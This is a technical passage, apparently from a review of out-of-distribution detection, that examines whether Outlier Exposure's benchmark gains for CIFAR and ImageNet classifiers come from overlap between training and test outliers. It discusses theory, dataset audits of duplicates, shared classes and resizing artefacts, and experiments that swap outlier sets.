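Chen and colleagues found something similar in experiments with CIFAR-10 and Tiny Images. The detector let through 2.2% of test outliers when training skipped none of the Tiny Images outliers, 1.7% when it skipped the hardest 12.5%, and 5.4% when it skipped the hardest 75%. They attribute the benefit of skipping a few to near-duplicates of CIFAR images that remained in Tiny Images.

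Much of the guarantee comes from fixing the shape of the detector in advance. In the one-dimensional example, a detector restricted to accepting an interval centred on the in-distribution data would reject the outliers at −3 even if it were trained only on those at 3. Neural networks aren't restricted in this way, and natural images don't form a ball.

### The diversity bound behind diverseMix

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, make weaker assumptions about shape. They prove an upper bound on a detector's test error that includes its training error, terms for sample size and model complexity, and a term for distribution shift. The shift term is the largest disagreement, on test data, between an ideal detector and any detector that does as well as possible on the training distribution.

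For example, suppose in-distribution data lie between −1 and 1 and training outliers lie between 2 and 4. The rules "flag everything above 1.5" and "flag everything more than 1.5 from zero" both make no training errors. If the test outliers lie between −4 and −2, the first rule misses all of them and the second catches them all. Adding more training outliers between 2 and 4 would never distinguish the two rules, but adding outliers between −4 and −2 would rule out the first.

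This is the idea behind their diversity theorem. Adding new classes of outliers can only shrink the set of detectors that fit the training distribution, so the worst disagreement can't grow. The theorem has three limits that matter for choosing a dataset:

- It compares upper bounds, so the actual error of a particular detector could still rise.
- It calls one set more diverse than another only if it contains everything in the other set plus new classes. Neither Tiny Images nor ImageNet contains the other, so the theorem can't rank them.
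- It doesn't separate diversity from leakage. Adding the test classes themselves to the training outliers would count as a gain in diversity.

The diverseMix method creates outliers by blending pairs of existing ones. The proof assumes that a blend of two classes belongs to neither, but the diversity theorem also needs the blend to be an outlier. In one dimension, a blend can fall inside the in-distribution data. For example, if that data is centred at zero, the midpoint of outliers at −3 and 3 is at its centre. This is less of a concern with photographs, since a blend of a bottle and a beach is unlikely to look like an in-distribution class such as a cat.

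Yao and colleagues also tested whether the
diversity or the number of training outliers matters more, with CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data. Shrinking the outlier set made little difference if it kept all 1,000 categories, but removing categories while keeping the size fixed made every method they tried clearly worse. This fits the theorem, but removing categories also makes the training outliers less likely to share classes with the test outliers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

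### When detection is learnable at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study what a detector can learn without training outliers. They ask whether one algorithm can approach the best possible error for every pairing of in-distribution data and outliers in a given family, as its in-distribution sample grows. No algorithm can do this if the family includes all pairings.

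The main obstacle is overlap, where the same image could come from either distribution. The best decision about such an image depends on how common outliers are at test time, which a learner can't estimate from in-distribution data alone. Ruling out overlap isn't always enough. For detectors built on fully connected networks, learning is possible for every non-overlapping pair of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible images of CIFAR's size, so meeting it is little help in practice.

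Detecting far outliers, which are separated from the in-distribution data by a fixed minimum distance, is learnable under fairly mild conditions. Fang and colleagues give CIFAR-10 against MNIST as an example of a far task. For near tasks, such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, they suspect that overlap may make detection unlearnable, but they leave the question open. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on how common outliers are.

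In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition of learnability by letting the required sample size depend on the data. Non-overlap alone still isn't enough, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But if outliers are always more than a distance $\tau$ from the in-distribution data, a detector that accepts anything within $\tau$ of a training image and flags the rest will work. Non-overlapping data with sufficiently smooth densities are also learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because the benchmarks have properties like these.

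These theorems don't apply directly to OE, because OE trains on outliers. But they show that a high score on far outliers isn't by itself evidence of leakage, since a detector can catch such outliers without training on any. A large gain on near outliers is harder to interpret, because it may come from training outliers that resemble the test set.

### The missing measurement

None of these results gives the distance between a real outlier set and a real test set. Computing the shift term in Yao and colleagues' bound requires knowing the test distribution, and nobody knows the probability density of Tiny Images or CIFAR-100 at a given image.

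In the one-dimensional example, a detector trained with outliers from $N(3,1)$ and tested on outliers from $N(m,1)$ has an AUROC of $\Phi(m/\sqrt2)$. The same detector scores 0.98 when $m=3$, 0.76 when $m=1$ and 0.24 when $m=-1$. The theory gives AUROC as a function of $m$, but finding the equivalent of $m$ for two image collections requires examining the images or measuring the distance between the datasets.

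## Audits of shared images, classes and processing

The full difference between training outliers and test outliers is hard to measure, but researchers have measured parts of it. Some looked for copies of the same image or for classes that appear in both sets, and others looked for traces of how the images were resized. Several also found that many test outliers show in-distribution objects. Correctly recognising these objects lowers a detector's score, whereas overlap between training and test outliers can raise it.

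### Removing the CIFAR images from Tiny Images

The original Outlier Exposure (OE) experiments risked image overlap because the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, as did CIFAR-100, one of the eight test outlier sets for CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the Tiny Images examples that appear in CIFAR and concluded that their training and test outliers were disjoint, but they don't describe how they found the matches. They also don't mention checking their other photographic test sets, such as Textures and Places365, for images that might be in Tiny Images.

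Without the filter, a random 300,000 of the 79.3 million images would contain about 38 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. AUROC is an average over the test outliers, so those 38 would make up 0.38% of it. AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 87.9% without OE. If training raised the leaked images to 100% and did nothing for the rest, the overall figure would rise by 0.0038 × 12.1, or about 0.05 percentage points, compared with the actual gain of 5.4 points.

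This limit depends on how much of the collection the network sees:

| Pictures from unfiltered Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 test images among them | Largest direct gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6 | 0.01 points |
| 300,000 | 38 | 0.05 points |
| 793,000 (1%) | 100 | 0.12 points |
| All 79.3 million | 10,000 | 12.1 points |

Hendrycks and colleagues often used around 1% of the collection, and found that 50,000 images worked almost as well. For samples of this size, the filter was a sensible precaution but probably made little difference to the score. An unfiltered sample would also do some harm, because a random 300,000 images would include about 190 CIFAR-10 training images, and the network would be trained to make both confident and uncertain predictions on them.

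The scores on individual test sets don't suggest much leakage either. If leaked CIFAR pictures had driven the improvement, CIFAR-100 should have improved more than the other photo test sets. Instead, AUROC rose by 5.4 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 9.3 on Textures, 8.5 on LSUN and 8.4 on Places365.

### Near-duplicates that exact matching misses

The calculation above assumes that each test image appears in Tiny Images once. But popular photographs circulate on the web in many versions, and a cropped, stretched or recoloured copy won't match the original pixel for pixel. A network can still treat the two as the same picture, especially since standard training shifts and flips images at random.

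Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, measured how common such copies are within CIFAR. They trained a small network on each training set and used its internal features to find the closest training image to every test image. Starting with the closest pairs, one annotator labeled each pair as exact duplicates, near-duplicates from the same camera shot, very similar, or different, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row were labeled different. The same procedure also found duplicates within the test sets.

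| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a duplicate in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Total as a share of the test set | 3.25% | 10% |
| Error of a ResNet-110 classifier on test images with a training duplicate | 0% | 2.9% |
| Error of the same classifier on the whole test set | 5.3% | 26.1% |

Most of the duplicates were near-duplicates. CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates, so a search for identical images would have missed all 286 of its duplicates. The count depends on how similar two images must be to qualify as duplicates. Barz and Denzler mention that an earlier study by Recht and colleagues put the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%.

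The error rates show that near-copies can strongly affect results on the duplicated images, but the effect on a whole benchmark was smaller. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images, average error rose by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100, and the ranking of the six networks they tested hardly changed.

These are pairs of CIFAR images, so they don't measure how many near-copies of CIFAR images remain in Tiny Images. That number could well be higher, because Krizhevsky ran a loose duplicate filter when building CIFAR, whereas Tiny Images was deduplicated only within each noun.

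Still, random sampling protects against this fairly well. Suppose every CIFAR-100 test image had ten near-copies in the collection, which seems like a lot. A random sample of 300,000 pictures would then include a copy of about 370 of the 10,000 test images, and the largest direct gain would be about 0.45 points, less than a tenth of OE's gain.

Methods that search a large pool for the most confusing outliers are more likely to select near-copies of in-distribution images, because these are among the most confusing. Chen and colleagues suspected this had happened when their ATOM detector improved after they skipped the hardest outliers.

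### Classes that remain among the training outliers

Removing the CIFAR images leaves all the other pictures of the same classes. Tiny Images has an average of 1,056 pictures per noun, so a random sample of 300,000 would contain about four from the search term "bottle", plus some from narrower terms such as "wine bottle". The 100 class names of CIFAR-100 would account for roughly 400 pictures, or 0.13% of the sample, before counting the narrower terms. These estimates are rough because nobody checked the labels. Some pictures from the search for "bottle" show no bottle, and many bottles appear in pictures from other searches.

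Tiny ImageNet, which some researchers now use instead, has much more class overlap. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) used WordNet to compare its 200 classes with those of CIFAR-100. They excluded the 42 classes (21%) that matched a CIFAR-100 class or were a narrower version of one, as "school bus" is of "bus".

Tiny ImageNet has 500 training images per class, so those 42 classes contain 21,000 images. If a CIFAR-10 detector is trained on the full set and tested on CIFAR-100, its training data therefore includes thousands of examples of the kinds of object in the test. The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark had a similar problem.

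Class overlap doesn't guarantee a high score, though. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained detectors for CIFAR-100, they removed the CIFAR images from their training outliers but left in other pictures of cats, ships and trucks. AUROC on CIFAR-10, which consists of such pictures, rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. These pictures may have been too rare in the sample to have much effect, or the two CIFAR sets may be too similar to tell apart easily.

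#### What the 300K Random Images filter covers

If the class filter behind 300K Random Images worked, class overlap can't explain the scores of a detector trained on the subset, either on CIFAR-100 or on scenes. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how they identified pictures from the CIFAR, Places and LSUN classes. Filtering by search noun would miss a ship in a picture from the search for "harbour". An image classifier would catch some of those ships but make other mistakes on pictures this small.

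Two audits of LSUN show that comparing class names can miss overlap in the images. Kim and colleagues compared LSUN's ten scene classes with CIFAR-100 in WordNet and found no overlap. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) sorted LSUN's 10,000 test images by what they show and assigned 2,429 of them to CIFAR-100 classes. Some overlap is expected because a photograph of a bedroom usually shows a bed, and CIFAR-100 has classes for beds, chairs and lamps.

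Other researchers have relied on the filter. In *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) write that 300K Random Images contains no images of CIFAR classes, but don't describe checking this themselves.

In one experiment, they gave extra pictures random CIFAR-10 labels and added them to a classifier's training data. When the extra pictures showed CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy fell no matter how many they added. With 300K Random Images, the harm faded as they added more. This indirectly suggests that CIFAR-10 classes don't make up a large part of the subset, although the experiment probably couldn't detect a share of one or two percent.

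The list of removed classes also omits textures and digits, which make up two of the usual test sets for CIFAR detectors. The Textures dataset includes categories such as "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", and Tiny Images presumably has pictures of honeycombs and cobwebs. Printed digits could remain on number plates, price tags and road signs. None of these audits counted either kind of picture.

### Resizing artefacts in the test sets

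A test set can be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to what its images show. Liang and colleagues made two of the most popular test sets for CIFAR detectors by shrinking photographs from LSUN and ImageNet. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) noticed in *CSI* that the shrunken images were covered in artificial noise, which they attributed to a faulty resizing procedure.

To see how much this noise gives away, they built a detector that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values, a quantity called total variation:

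$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}}\big(x_i-x_j\big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs. A smooth image has a low total variation and a grainy one has a high total variation. The outlier score is the distance from the average of the $M$ training images:

$$s(x)=\Big|\,\mathrm{TV}(x)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{TV}(x_m)\Big|.$$

Tack and colleagues then made new versions of both test sets with a standard resizing function. The table compares AUROC for the smoothness score, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored by maximum softmax probability (MSP), and their own detector, CSI, which they trained here without class labels.

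| Test outliers | Smoothness score | Classifier with MSP | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original | 95.7 | 90.7 | 97.5 |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.1 | 87.5 | 90.3 |
| ImageNet, original | 90.5 | 88.3 | 97.6 |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.8 | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| SVHN | 85.9 | 88.6 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 85.8 | 89.2 |

The smoothness score beat the ordinary classifier on both original sets but was close to guessing on the corrected ones. The classifier lost only 3.2 points on LSUN and 0.9 on ImageNet, so the noise seems to have helped it little. CSI lost 7.2 and 4.3 points, and three other detectors trained without labels each lost more than 10 points on LSUN.

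The smoothness score reached 85.9% on SVHN, but nobody has attributed that result to faulty resizing. The score is probably high because house numbers contain less fine detail than photographs of animals and vehicles.

The corrected sets also contain different photographs, so resizing may not explain the whole drop. Yang and colleagues separated the two changes for CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet. They compared the nearest-neighbour resizing used for the original test images with bilinear resizing. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one source pixel for each new pixel and skips the others, which leaves a grainy picture, while bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels.

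They tested four detectors: ODIN, one based on the energy score (a combination of all the logits), and two that train on outliers, MCD and UDG. MCD trains a network with two classifiers to disagree about outliers, and UDG is their own method. Each cell below gives FPR95 (here, the share of outliers that the detector accepts) followed by AUROC.

| Test outliers | ODIN | Energy | MCD | UDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
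| Test images, nearest-neighbour | 0.5 / 99.8 | 1.6 / 99.5 | 0.01 / 99.9 | 12.3 / 97.9 |
| Validation images, nearest-neighbour | 14.3 / 97.3 | 22.8 / 95.9 | 59.1 / 93.3 | 18.3 / 96.7 |
| Validation images, bilinear | 49.9 / 88.3 | 45.6 / 90.2 | 61.5 / 89.3 | 43.7 / 91.0 |
| The same, with CIFAR-10 objects counted as in-distribution | 55.0 / 88.8 | 50.6 / 90.4 | 68.6 / 88.9 | 48.3 / 91.1 |

The second and third rows differ only in resizing, but three of the four detectors let through at least 22 percentage points more of the outliers in the third row. This is the clearest evidence that the old test sets inflated scores.

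MCD is the exception, because most of its drop comes from switching to other pictures from the same collection, before the resizing is changed. The released MCD model seems to have adapted to something specific to the original test files, though Yang and colleagues don't identify what.

The artefacts don't seem to favour detectors trained on outliers. The change in resizing lowered AUROC by 5.7 points for both the energy detector and UDG, which trains on Tiny ImageNet, so the grainy images had inflated both scores equally.

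Kim and colleagues give a more extreme example. They tested the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of each class. Earlier work had reported an AUROC of 98.2% for this detector with CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data and the resized LSUN pictures as outliers. Kim and colleagues got 51.8% on a corrected LSUN set, but they had trained their classifier on only 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes, so some of the difference may come from the setup.

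#### When the training data has artefacts too

Kim and colleagues found the same noise in Tiny ImageNet itself. A detector that trains on Tiny ImageNet as outliers could learn to recognise this noise and use it to flag the old resized LSUN pictures. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by making a new version of Tiny ImageNet from the original ImageNet photographs.

The problem could also arise when Tiny ImageNet is the in-distribution data. Hendrycks and colleagues trained such a detector with outliers from the full ImageNet collection, and AUROC rose from 76.9% to 99.8% on Places365 and from 74.2% to 99.9% on LSUN. One possible explanation is that the network learned to flag any photograph without Tiny ImageNet's noise, but the paper doesn't test this.

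Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar shortcut in their text experiments. Detection improved significantly when they processed the training outliers to look more like the in-distribution text. They explain that otherwise the network can meet the training objective by using superficial cues, which makes it a weaker detector.

### In-distribution objects in the CIFAR test outliers

The final row of the resizing table involves a different fault. Researchers usually count every image from another dataset as an outlier, whatever it shows. But Tiny ImageNet includes three classes of cat and six of dog, and CIFAR-10 has classes for both. If a CIFAR-10 detector correctly accepts a picture of a tabby cat from Tiny ImageNet, the benchmark counts this as an error.

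To fix this, Yang and colleagues created a benchmark called SCOOD (semantically coherent out-of-distribution detection). They first picked out whole classes that match an in-distribution class, such as Chihuahua for "dog". They then manually filtered images from unrelated classes to find in-distribution objects. The table shows how many supposed outliers turned out to be in-distribution.

| Test set | Images | In-distribution for CIFAR-10 | In-distribution for CIFAR-100 |
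|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 (12%) | 2,502 (25%) |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 (0.02%) | 2,429 (24%) |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 (3.6%) | 2,727 (7.5%) |

They counted none in Textures, SVHN or the other CIFAR dataset.

These counts limit how well a detector can score if it judges images only by what they show. A detector that ranked every true outlier above every in-distribution image, but couldn't tell a Tiny ImageNet cat from a CIFAR cat, would have to guess on the 12% of "outliers" that are really in-distribution. Its AUROC would be 0.88 × 100% + 0.12 × 50%, or about 94%, and its FPR95 would be about 11.5%.

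ODIN, the energy detector and MCD all scored above 99% on the original Tiny ImageNet test images, with an FPR95 below 2%. To score that well, they must have rejected most of the cats and dogs. If the original test images contain about the same share of in-distribution objects, detectors that rely on content should not score this high. This is strong evidence that the detectors used differences between the collections, such as graininess.

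In the resizing table, AUROC barely moved and FPR95 got worse by about 5 to 7 points once such images no longer counted as outliers. This is probably because Yang and colleagues moved the images to the in-distribution side instead of deleting them. The detectors now had to accept cats and dogs from Tiny ImageNet, and they were less confident about those than about CIFAR images. Accepting 95% of the enlarged in-distribution set therefore meant lowering the confidence threshold, which let through more true outliers.

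#### Training outliers with the same fault

SCOOD still has source overlap, because its detectors train on Tiny ImageNet's training images and Tiny ImageNet is one of its six outlier test sets. A detector can't easily exploit this overlap by flagging everything that looks like Tiny ImageNet, since it would then reject the 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images it should accept.

OE helped much less here than in the original experiments. For CIFAR-10, it lowered the average FPR95 from 58.3% to 50.5%, but average AUROC also fell, from 89.3% to 88.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, FPR95 fell by 6 points. The largest improvement was on SVHN, where FPR95 fell from 50.3% to 20.9%, although street numbers look nothing like the training outliers.

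The gain is small partly because the training outliers also include cats and dogs, which are CIFAR-10 classes. Outlier Exposure teaches the network to be unsure about them, which conflicts with the classification task. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.9% to 91.9%.

UDG is designed to correct for in-distribution images among the training outliers during training. It groups all the training images by their features, and if more than 80% of a group are labelled images of one class, it gives the unlabelled images in that group the same label. Adding this step to OE cut the average FPR95 from 50.5% to 40.9%. In-distribution images among the outliers can therefore make detection much worse, at least when the outliers come from a set like Tiny ImageNet that contains many of them.

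Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that images collected from the web often include in-distribution objects and that cleaning them by hand is expensive. Their method sorts the unlabelled images into in-distribution, outlier and uncertain, and leaves the uncertain ones out of training. *SCOOD* is also used to test detectors that don't train on outliers, as in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022), which also compares detectors on several versions of LSUN.

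### Contamination in the ImageNet test outliers

Contamination is much more common when ImageNet-1K is the in-distribution data, because its 1,000 classes cover many everyday things. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of 12 test sets. They counted an image as contaminated if it showed an object from any ImageNet-1K class, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

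| Test outliers for ImageNet-1K | Share containing an in-distribution object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Textures, without four overlapping categories | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

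With 400 images per set, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the differences between the cleanest and dirtiest sets.

Some of the contamination comes from classes that match by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. In other cases the object is incidental, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky" or a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures. Checking class names can't catch these incidental objects. Removing four matching categories from Textures lowered its contamination rate only from 25.6% to 20.0%.

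Contamination makes good detectors look worse than they are. A perfect detector that treated contaminated images as in-distribution would have an AUROC of only about 70% on Places. Contamination can also distort comparisons between classifiers. For example, a strong classifier may confidently recognise oranges in the background of a photo of a flying fox, while a weaker one is confused by the picture and has low confidence. Because the benchmark labels the photo out-of-distribution, the weaker classifier scores better on it.

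When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the false positive rate of a vision transformer (a type of image network) fell by 25.6% with MSP and by 33.2% with the Mahalanobis score. The contamination had therefore made the gap between the two methods look smaller than it was. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors on Species were images that contained in-distribution objects.

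They then built a cleaner test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, using a classifier's top five predictions to remind them which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to look for. In their view, no automatic filter can replace manual inspection, because a filter good enough to clean a difficult test set would already be a solution to the detection problem.

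The audit covered only test outliers. Five of the 12 test sets came from the full ImageNet collection with the ImageNet-1K classes excluded, but between 20% and 53% of their images still contained in-distribution objects. For instance, the full collection has a class for pickles, which overlaps with the ImageNet-1K class for cucumbers. Researchers prepare training outliers from ImageNet-21K-P in much the same way, so these probably contain many in-distribution objects too.

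If training on such images makes a detector less confident about cucumbers, it may score higher on a contaminated test set, where rejecting cucumbers counts as correct. The same contamination could lower the scores of detectors not trained on outliers. ImageNet-O takes its 2,000 images from the same full collection, so a detector trained on ImageNet-21K-P may also have been trained on some of these test images unless they were removed first.

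## Experiments that swap one set of training outliers for another

An audit of shared classes doesn't measure how much they raise a score. A more direct test is to train the same classifier with two different sets of outliers and compare the results on the same test outliers. If the gains depend on training outliers that happen to resemble the test outliers, they should disappear when a different set is used for training.

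### The original results

In the experiments that introduced Outlier Exposure (OE), Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers. Averaged over eight sets of test outliers, OE reduced FPR95 (here, the share of in-distribution images that raise a false alarm) from 34.9% to 9.5% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 62.7% to 38.5% for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

Three of the eight sets are artificial: Gaussian noise, noise in which every colour value is one of two extremes, and computer-generated blobs. On these three, the CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 fell from 26.1% to 0.6%. On the four sets of photographs without digits (Textures, Places365, LSUN and CIFAR-100), it fell from 43.1% to 17.4%. The artificial sets therefore make the overall average look better, but the gain on photographs is still large.

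The gain almost disappeared when the test outliers were very similar to the in-distribution data. As mentioned earlier, the CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC rose by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 pictures. The gain was also small for a classifier of the 365 scene categories in Places365, which Hendrycks and colleagues trained with outliers from the full ImageNet collection. Its AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1% on 69 scene categories outside those 365, compared with a rise from 66.6% to 91.4% on Textures.

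### Varying the kind and number of outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried several other sources of training outliers. Adding noise to in-distribution images didn't help with new outliers. Images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce artificial pictures, helped a little, raising the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%. Further training of the same network on real photographs raised it to 97.2%.

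To study the effect of outlier diversity, they trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes. They reported AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged images that are really outliers as the detector catches more of them. Their tests had one outlier for every five in-distribution images, so guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%.

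| Training outliers for CIFAR-10 | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Average AUPR across the eight test sets rose by 19.3 points with ten classes and by 26.1 with fifty, and adding more classes made little difference. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether CIFAR-100 remained among the test outliers in this experiment. If it did, the training and test outliers shared classes, but that overlap can explain only part of the gain. AUPR on CIFAR-100 was 55.8% without OE, so even a perfect score there would have raised the average by just 5.5 points.

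The experiment doesn't fully separate diversity from size, because adding classes also adds images. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so ten classes supply at most 5,000 and fifty supply at most 25,000. A fairer comparison uses 50,000 images from each dataset. As noted earlier, 50,000 pictures from Tiny Images worked almost as well as the larger samples. All 100 CIFAR-100 classes together contain the same number of training images but gave an AUPR about five points lower. This suggests that the variety of Tiny Images helps even when the number of images is the same.

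Diversity isn't the whole explanation either. Hendrycks and colleagues report that training a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the outliers hardly improved on the baseline. It was trained on as many outlier classes as the weakest CIFAR-10 experiment in the table, and ten times as many outlier images. The same number of outlier classes can therefore help a lot or hardly at all, depending on the in-distribution data.

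One swap outside vision made almost no difference. For a classifier of film reviews, replacing Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 90.1%. Without training outliers, it was 61.6%.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that training and test outliers "need not be close" for OE to help. Their main example is a house-number classifier that was already very good at flagging emojis and got better after training on photographs. The result for two-valued noise is more convincing. Photographs look nothing like this noise, but training on them raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on it from 79.9% to 99.8%.

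They found that closeness between the training outliers and the *in-distribution* data can matter more. When they gave the hardest training outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest test outliers but got slightly worse on noise.

### Measuring how close two outlier sets are

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, attribute OE's strong results on existing benchmarks largely to overlap between the training and test outliers. They mean overlap in a network's feature space, where two images are close if the network computes similar numbers for them just before classifying them. Two sets can overlap in this sense without sharing any images or classes.

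They measured closeness in two ways. The first takes each test outlier, finds its $K$ nearest neighbours among the training outliers, and averages the distances:

$$D_{\text{nn}} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(z_i, a_{i,k}).$$

Here $N$ is the number of test outliers, $z_i$ is the feature vector of test outlier $i$, and $a_{i,k}$ is the feature vector of its $k$-th nearest training outlier. All feature vectors are scaled to length one, so large features alone can't make an image count as distant.

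The second measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the two sets as wholes. It uses a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large when two images are similar. With test outliers $x, x'$ and training outliers $a, a'$, it is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(a,a')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,a)].$$

The distance is zero if images from different sets are on average as similar as images from the same set. Wang and colleagues use a deep kernel, which bases similarity partly on the network's features.

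The first distance measures whether the training outliers *cover* the test outliers, and the second measures whether the two sets *match*, so one can be small when the other is large. For example, if the training outliers cover a thousand kinds of picture equally and the test outliers are all honeycombs, one of those kinds, then every test image has close neighbours in the training set and the first distance is small. But the second distance is large, because most of the training set looks nothing like a honeycomb.

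With both measures, Wang and colleagues found that detection was better when the training outliers were closer to the test outliers. The density-ratio result predicts this whether the closeness comes from leakage or from good coverage. A large training set is meant to cover many kinds of outlier, so a small distance to the test outliers isn't by itself evidence of cheating. It would be a problem if the training outliers were unusually close to the benchmark's outliers but much further from those that occur in real use. Measuring that would require a sample of outliers from real use.

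The evidence is also correlational. Wang and colleagues compare distance with the final AUROC, not with the improvement due to OE. Some test sets are harder than others for any detector. For example, an ImageNet classifier trained without outliers had an AUROC of only 67.9% on corrupted copies of ImageNet images. If such a set is also far from the training outliers, it strengthens the correlation even though the distance didn't make it hard.

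They also searched the in-distribution images and training outliers together for the nearest neighbours of individual test images. In the small-scale tests, the neighbours were training outliers, but in the ImageNet tests they often were not. However, they ran this search in networks already trained with OE. OE trains a network to respond similarly to all outliers, so a test outlier that the network handles well will tend to be near the training outliers. Some of the closeness could therefore be a result of good detection rather than its cause.

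### Replacing 300K Random Images with YFCC-15M

Wang and colleagues also swapped outlier sets directly, training CIFAR-10 classifiers with either 300K Random Images (the filtered subset of Tiny Images) or YFCC-15M (15 million photographs from Flickr). They scored each image by its largest logit.

The experiments used six standard outlier sets and four "open-set" splits, where a classifier learns some classes and has to flag others. In one split, the classifier learns six CIFAR-10 classes and the other four are outliers. In two more, it learns four CIFAR-10 classes, and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes are outliers. The fourth split uses Tiny ImageNet. The table shows AUROC, and the average over the six standard sets includes SVHN.

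| Test outliers | No training outliers | 300K Random Images | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 91.5 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Places365 | 91.6 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| LSUN, cropped | 96.9 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| LSUN, resized | 96.1 | 98.5 | 94.5 |
| iSUN | 95.5 | 98.6 | 94.6 |
| Average of six sets | 94.4 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| Average of four open-set splits | 90.3 | 93.6 | 88.6 |

On the six standard test sets, replacing 300K Random Images with YFCC-15M preserved about three quarters of the gain from OE. If OE worked there only because 300K Random Images happened to match the test sets, the swap should have reduced the gain by much more than one point.

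YFCC-15M did better on Textures and Places365, perhaps because Flickr has so many pictures of scenery, whereas the makers of 300K Random Images tried to filter out the classes of Places. Nearly all of its worse average came from iSUN and the resized LSUN pictures, on which it did worse than training without outliers. Tack and colleagues found heavy resizing noise in the resized LSUN pictures. Since YFCC-15M did well on cropped LSUN pictures, the way the images were shrunk may matter more here than what they show.

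The open-set splits support Wang and colleagues more strongly. With 50 CIFAR-100 classes as test outliers, AUROC was 91.8% without training outliers, 98.7% with 300K Random Images and 89.3% with YFCC-15M. On the Tiny ImageNet split, all three figures were between 80% and 82%. So 300K Random Images helped only on the splits that test on CIFAR pictures, which come from the same parent collection as 300K Random Images.

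That looks like source overlap, but the *in-distribution* images in these three splits also come from Tiny Images, which suggests another possible explanation. A network that trains on CIFAR and 300K Random Images can't easily separate them by how they were collected or shrunk, so it has to learn something about their content. With Flickr photographs as the training outliers, it may rely on those differences in collection and shrinking instead. This would fit Hendrycks and colleagues' observation that training outliers work better when they resemble the in-distribution data. Telling the two explanations apart would require training outliers that resemble the in-distribution images but come from a different source than the test outliers.

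#### The training recipe matters too

Swapping the outlier set lowered AUROC on the six standard test sets by one point, but changing the training settings lowered it by more than ten. When Wang and colleagues trained with 300K Random Images and the settings from the official OE code, the average was 88.0% instead of 98.6%. Comparing outlier sets across papers with different training settings is therefore unreliable.

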